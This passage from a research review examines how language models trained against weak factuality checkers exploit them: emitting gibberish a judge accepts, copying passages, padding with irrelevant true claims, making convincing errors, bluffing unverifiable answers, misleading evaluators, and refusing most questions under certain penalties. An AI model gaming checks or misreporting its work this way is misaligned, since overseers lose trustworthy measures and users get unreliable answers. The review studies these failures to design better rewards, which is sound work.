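Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods whose predictions tracked accuracy more closely than political leaning on LIAR. They failed on a similar test with online comments, where the prompt asked about sexual content but the predictions tracked toxicity at least as closely. On the command sequences, adding the mostly safe training data to the easy labels lowered performance from 87% to 75% or less. The earlier *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar examples and subtracting each group's average, but this didn't noticeably improve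 CCS or PCA when the prompt included the professor's answer.

These tests may understate how well easy-to-hard training works. Comparing numbers has little in common with judging political statements, and a developer could choose easy questions much closer to the real task. Canavan and colleagues also didn't test fine-tuning, which Wen and colleagues used to get most of their best results.

### Is the signal missing, or just hard to find?

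There is fairly strong evidence that models represent truth internally, at least for facts they have learned, but only weak evidence that unsupervised methods can reliably find this representation. The probes in *Inside-Out*, and the ones unaffected by Alice's opinion, were trained on correct labels. Unsupervised methods did well mainly when truth was already the most prominent feature that fitted the prompt.

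With good labels, a model's internal states can supply a useful reward for factual writing. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal states of Gemma-3-12B to flag likely hallucinations and to judge the model's attempts to retract or correct them. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search. The probes then provided the rewards for reinforcement learning, at about one ninetieth of the cost of using Gemini.

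Hallucinations fell by 58% when the probes also monitored the trained policy and chose the best of 32 corrections. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the policy making fewer errors, 13 from successful corrections, and 35 from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it. The original model with the same monitoring achieved about half the total reduction, so much of the benefit didn't depend on training.

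A developer without a stronger model would have to choose carefully which claims to label. If popular belief is right about 97% of claims, only about 3 in 100 randomly chosen claims would distinguish a checker for truth from a checker for popularity. Labeling 100 known misconceptions would be far more informative, but would still miss misconceptions that nobody has noticed yet.

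## What a model learns when it is trained hard against a weak checker

A developer who tests a checker before training learns its error rates on the claims the policy makes at that point. Training then makes the false claims that the checker catches rarer, while those it misses earn the same reward as true ones. The checker therefore accepts a growing share of the false claims that remain, so its false-acceptance rate f rises even though the checker stays the same.

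Take the earlier policy, with 80 true claims out of 100, and a checker with t = 0.85 and an initial f of 0.40. Suppose training only replaces false claims the checker catches with false claims it misses.

| f | Claims accepted, out of 100 | True share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 76 | 89.5% |
| 0.50 | 78 | 87.2% |
| 0.60 | 80 | 85.0% |
| 0.70 | 82 | 82.9% |
| 0.80 | 84 | 81.0% |
| 0.85 | 85 | 80.0% |

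The policy's score, the share of its claims that the checker accepts, rises by nine points although the policy is no more truthful. Filtering with the checker helps less with each row, and not at all in the last, where f equals t. Conditions during a single round of selection are close to those in the first row, but a long training run can end close to the last.

### How far the false-acceptance rate rises

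Gupta and Joshi suspected that tests on fixed sets of answers understate the errors a policy can exploit, but they found no direct measurement during reinforcement learning. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) provides one for grade-school mathematics. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO, using rewards from a frozen judge that did not see the correct answers. Wang measured f at a fixed threshold, set so that each judge accepted 80% of correct solutions before training.

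| Judge | Policy | f before | f late in training | Policy accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.45 | 0.99 | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.86 | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 0.16 | 0.47 | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 0.22 | 0.54 | 61% | 61% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.55 | 0.99 | 61% | 46.5% |

The last judge is close to a peer, since it solves 58.5% of the problems itself. Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four points in any of the 12 pairings Wang tested. Training on correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller one no clear gain, so only the larger policy's lack of improvement can be attributed to the judge.

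Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training held up better over longer runs. The gap in ability between judge and policy was a weaker predictor, although 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. Size alone was also a poor predictor. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, f moved 37% of the way from its initial value to 1 for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo.

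Researchers call this problem over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the classic pattern in 2023. They trained a policy against one reward model and treated a second model's score as the true measure of quality. That score rose and then fell. Wang reports that larger reward models were less prone to over-optimization, while a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion. Wang also cites a 2026 study in which Kenton and colleagues trained a policy against a judge weaker than itself. When they weakened the judge further, the policy exploited it sooner.

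A model trained against a weak checker can learn crude exploits. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter checker did well on a fixed set of mathematics answers, but its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts after about 450 training updates. The policy had learned to output a single character such as "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the checker accepted, and accuracy then collapsed.

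### Saying less and saying nothing

A policy can raise its factuality score even when the checker makes no mistakes. It can say less, as happened when Li and colleagues rewarded only the peer checker's score in KLCF. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found several other shortcuts in answers based on retrieved passages. They rewarded policies of 3 to 9 billion parameters for the share of an answer's sentences that a 7-billion-parameter checker marked as supported.

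The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on one set of questions. An "empty" sentence is one the checker accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The exact-match score measures whether the answer contains the expected facts.

| Training | Reward | Words per answer | Copied text | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
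| None | 87.1 | 73.5 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 13.7 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 92.3 | 60.0 | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 36.9 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 55.7 | 53.4% | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

The model trained with plain GRPO nearly maximized the reward by cutting its answers to 14 words and copying most of them from the passages. Copying is safe because a passage almost always supports a sentence taken from it. On these questions, the untrained model's own sentences were unsupported 3.7 times as often as the sentences it copied.

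Each penalty stopped one shortcut but led to another. With the copying penalty, the policy declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions. Empty sentences and refusals rose together, so many of the empty sentences were probably refusals. This makes empty sentences an imperfect measure of vague wording, which is harder to count.

### Padding and drifting off the question

A reward for detail, meant to discourage short answers, can lead a policy to add detail that nobody asked for. Chen and colleagues tested the parts of their reward separately on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The figures are averages over six benchmarks, and GPT-4o made the comparisons in the last column.

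| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, ten times the weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

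Rewarding detail as well as precision improved both factual measures but made the answers worse, because the policy added general statements that were true but irrelevant. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few specifics, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A better checker wouldn't have helped, because the claims were true.

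Chen and colleagues' main model was trained for precision and relevance, with no separate weight on detail, yet it stated more supported facts than the original. Amatya and colleagues point out that the precision term favors longer answers because its denominator has 1 added to it. If every claim is correct, an answer with one claim scores 1/2 and an answer with twenty scores 20/21, or about 0.95.

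In Amatya and colleagues' shorter rerun, this reward also rose with the number of irrelevant supported claims. But training may not have caused the padding there, because removing irrelevant claims lowered the original model's precision on biographies more (from 35.1% to 28.3%) than the trained model's (from 34.2% to 30.1%).

Padding is easier to measure when a program can determine which statements matter. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model explained why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request. One checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that cited every feature always passed. In two training runs against this checker, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. In the first run, the checker's final score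 was 0.94, but the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score raised it to an average of 0.871 over two runs.

Arunkumar and colleagues call a checker optimistic if its scores are too high on average and pessimistic if they are too low. For the same amount of ranking error reaching the policy, optimistic checkers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an uncertainty range from 1.0 to 10.5. The padding-prone checker also did much less damage in the second implementation.

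Policies also got worse when they were trained against a checker that scored too low because it randomly misread 15% of the features. They finished at 0.678 and 0.648, below the starting point and close to the policies that had learned to pad. The case for a strict checker is therefore weaker than it looks from the ratio.

Checklists can also encourage padding. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, rewarding it for meeting listed criteria. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of criteria newly accepted by the training checker that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

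But even with the better checker, factual correctness on the medical questions fell by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale, and relevance fell by 1.10. Only completeness improved. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalized errors. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a second reward that requires every part of an answer to be necessary and correct. It reports that this method balances completeness and overall quality better than other checklist methods.

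### More convincing mistakes

The wrong solutions in Wang's experiments mostly looked like ordinary mathematics. One problem asked how many pictures three people drew in total. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. A similar error in factual writing would be one wrong date in a well-written biography.

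People can miss such errors too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators without being trained to. In Wang's summary, training can make answers more convincing without making them more correct.

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with a separate, stronger judge, while those trained with non-reasoning judges didn't. But the policies trained with reasoning judges succeeded partly by producing outputs that fooled judges in general, including on a widely used benchmark.

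### When bluffing pays

A policy may also learn to give an answer that nobody can check. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses the example of a model that decides whether a program is correct. If the model calls the program buggy, it must give an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm this. Tests can't prove that a program is correct, so suppose the model receives a reward of b whenever it says "correct". It can then bluff by calling a buggy program correct, and it will always receive b. If it looks for a failing input instead, it receives r if it finds one, or qr on average if it succeeds with probability q.

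If k of the n answers in a GRPO group are bluffs, the average bluff's reward differs from the group average by

((n − k) / n) · (b − qr)

Bluffing therefore becomes more common if b is greater than qr, and honest attempts become more common if b is less than qr. For a model with q = 0.735, honest attempts become more common only if r is more than about 1.36 times b.

This rule predicted the outcome well in logic puzzles, code and mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in near-total bluffing. Some runs just below 1 recovered because training improved the honest attempts. At a ratio of 0.95 on one set of puzzles, honesty fell to 6–48% in four runs, then returned to 68–85%. In nine comparison runs with ratios below 1, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward, and honesty collapsed every time. The puzzle models whose honesty collapsed still represented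 the truth internally, since a probe fitted before training could distinguish the two kinds of puzzle afterwards.

Rewarding the honest answer too heavily also does harm. At a reward ratio of 3, two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74%. A temporary high reward worked better. On harder puzzles, models first trained with high rewards for valid answers ended 78 to 82% honest after the reward was cut, compared with 20 to 47% for models trained at the lower reward throughout.

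A factual checker creates a similar incentive if it accepts claims it has found no evidence for. Training then rewards an obscure invented detail more reliably than a claim the checker can test.

### Fabricated citations

An invented reference seems to be a bluff of this kind, because it can pass for a real one unless somebody looks it up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested 12 open models from different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Three were base models, trained only to predict text, and the rest had received further training. On questions about obscure but real publications, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final versions.

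Asking for citations widened the difference. Across all questions, the request raised the rate from 34.2% to 73.7% in the models with further training and lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources had a smaller effect, so length doesn't explain the whole increase.

These results are compatible with reward hacking, but Naboulsi concludes only "possibly, but not proven". Naboulsi had predicted that further training would raise fabrication most on obscure publications, where a real source is hardest to recall. This pattern didn't appear in the data or in a repeat with 15 models. The increase in fabrication may reflect ordinary instruction-following rather than reward hacking. Base models rarely cite anything, so they have few chances to invent a source. In one model family, 5.3% of the base model's answers contained a citation, compared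 with 76.3% of the final model's.

The timing of the increase is another reason to doubt that the reward caused it. Fabrication rose most steeply during supervised fine-tuning, when models imitate example answers, before any checker had rewarded the models' own answers. To show that a reward causes fabrication, someone would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards.

### How well the remedies work

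Judging new answers in each round, as RLAIF-V does, keeps the feedback current, but a checker that stays the same keeps missing the same kinds of errors. In GRPO experiments by Wang and by Pham and colleagues, the policies received new verdicts at every update and still exploited the reward. FactAlign also collects new samples periodically. The original version gained 24.8 points on a combined measure of precision and detail, but a three-round reproduction by Amatya and colleagues lost 2.6. The reproduction left out some general training data, and the original method also failed to improve without that data, so the new samples alone weren't enough.

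**Limits on drift.** In Pham and colleagues' experiment, the drift penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. With a smaller Qwen model, refusals rose from 5% to 44% on average over five sets of questions. Stopping training early can also limit drift. On an independent medical benchmark, Mahmoud and colleagues' policy trained with the weaker checker peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450, while the checker's score kept rising.

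Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second checker. They had the policy write answers with the grading criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the criteria. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 updates of when the stronger judges' scores peaked.

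A held-out checker from another model family helped Mahmoud and colleagues notice that training had stopped working, but such a checker can share the training checker's mistakes. Wang gave a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge, but some that had fooled the stronger Qwen judges did. The errors that a good checker misses may therefore be the hardest for another checker to find.

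Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims. The two initially agreed on 78% of the claims, and an automatic checker with web search agreed with their consensus on 84%. Where both people agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected, so it was too strict. Human audits can reveal this kind of bias, but disagreement between annotators may hide small changes in accuracy.

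Pham and colleagues also changed the reward so that a sentence earns credit only if the policy didn't copy it, the passages support it, and the question alone doesn't. GRPO then compares individual sentences instead of whole answers. Across 20 combinations of models and question sets, the median error rate of self-written sentences fell by 38% and the number of supported ones rose by 46%, as measured with held-out checkers. Human annotators separately checked one Llama model and found 24.8% of sentences unsupported after training, compared with 33.2% before. But the method doesn't reward refusals, so the models declined to answer less often when the passages didn't contain the answer.

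**Credit for abstention.** Rewarding "I don't know" addresses that problem, but the size of the reward matters. KnowRL, another method in Amatya and colleagues' study, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores better on average than declining only if the model is more than two thirds likely to be right. When the researchers used the published learning rate or skipped a preliminary stage of supervised training, their models learned to decline almost every question.

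Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar limit using mathematics problems that their model answered correctly 70% of the time. A correct answer earned 1 point and "I don't know" earned 0. Their rule predicts that the model should keep answering if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 2.3 points. The model actually kept answering at a penalty of about 3, but answered almost nothing at about 9.
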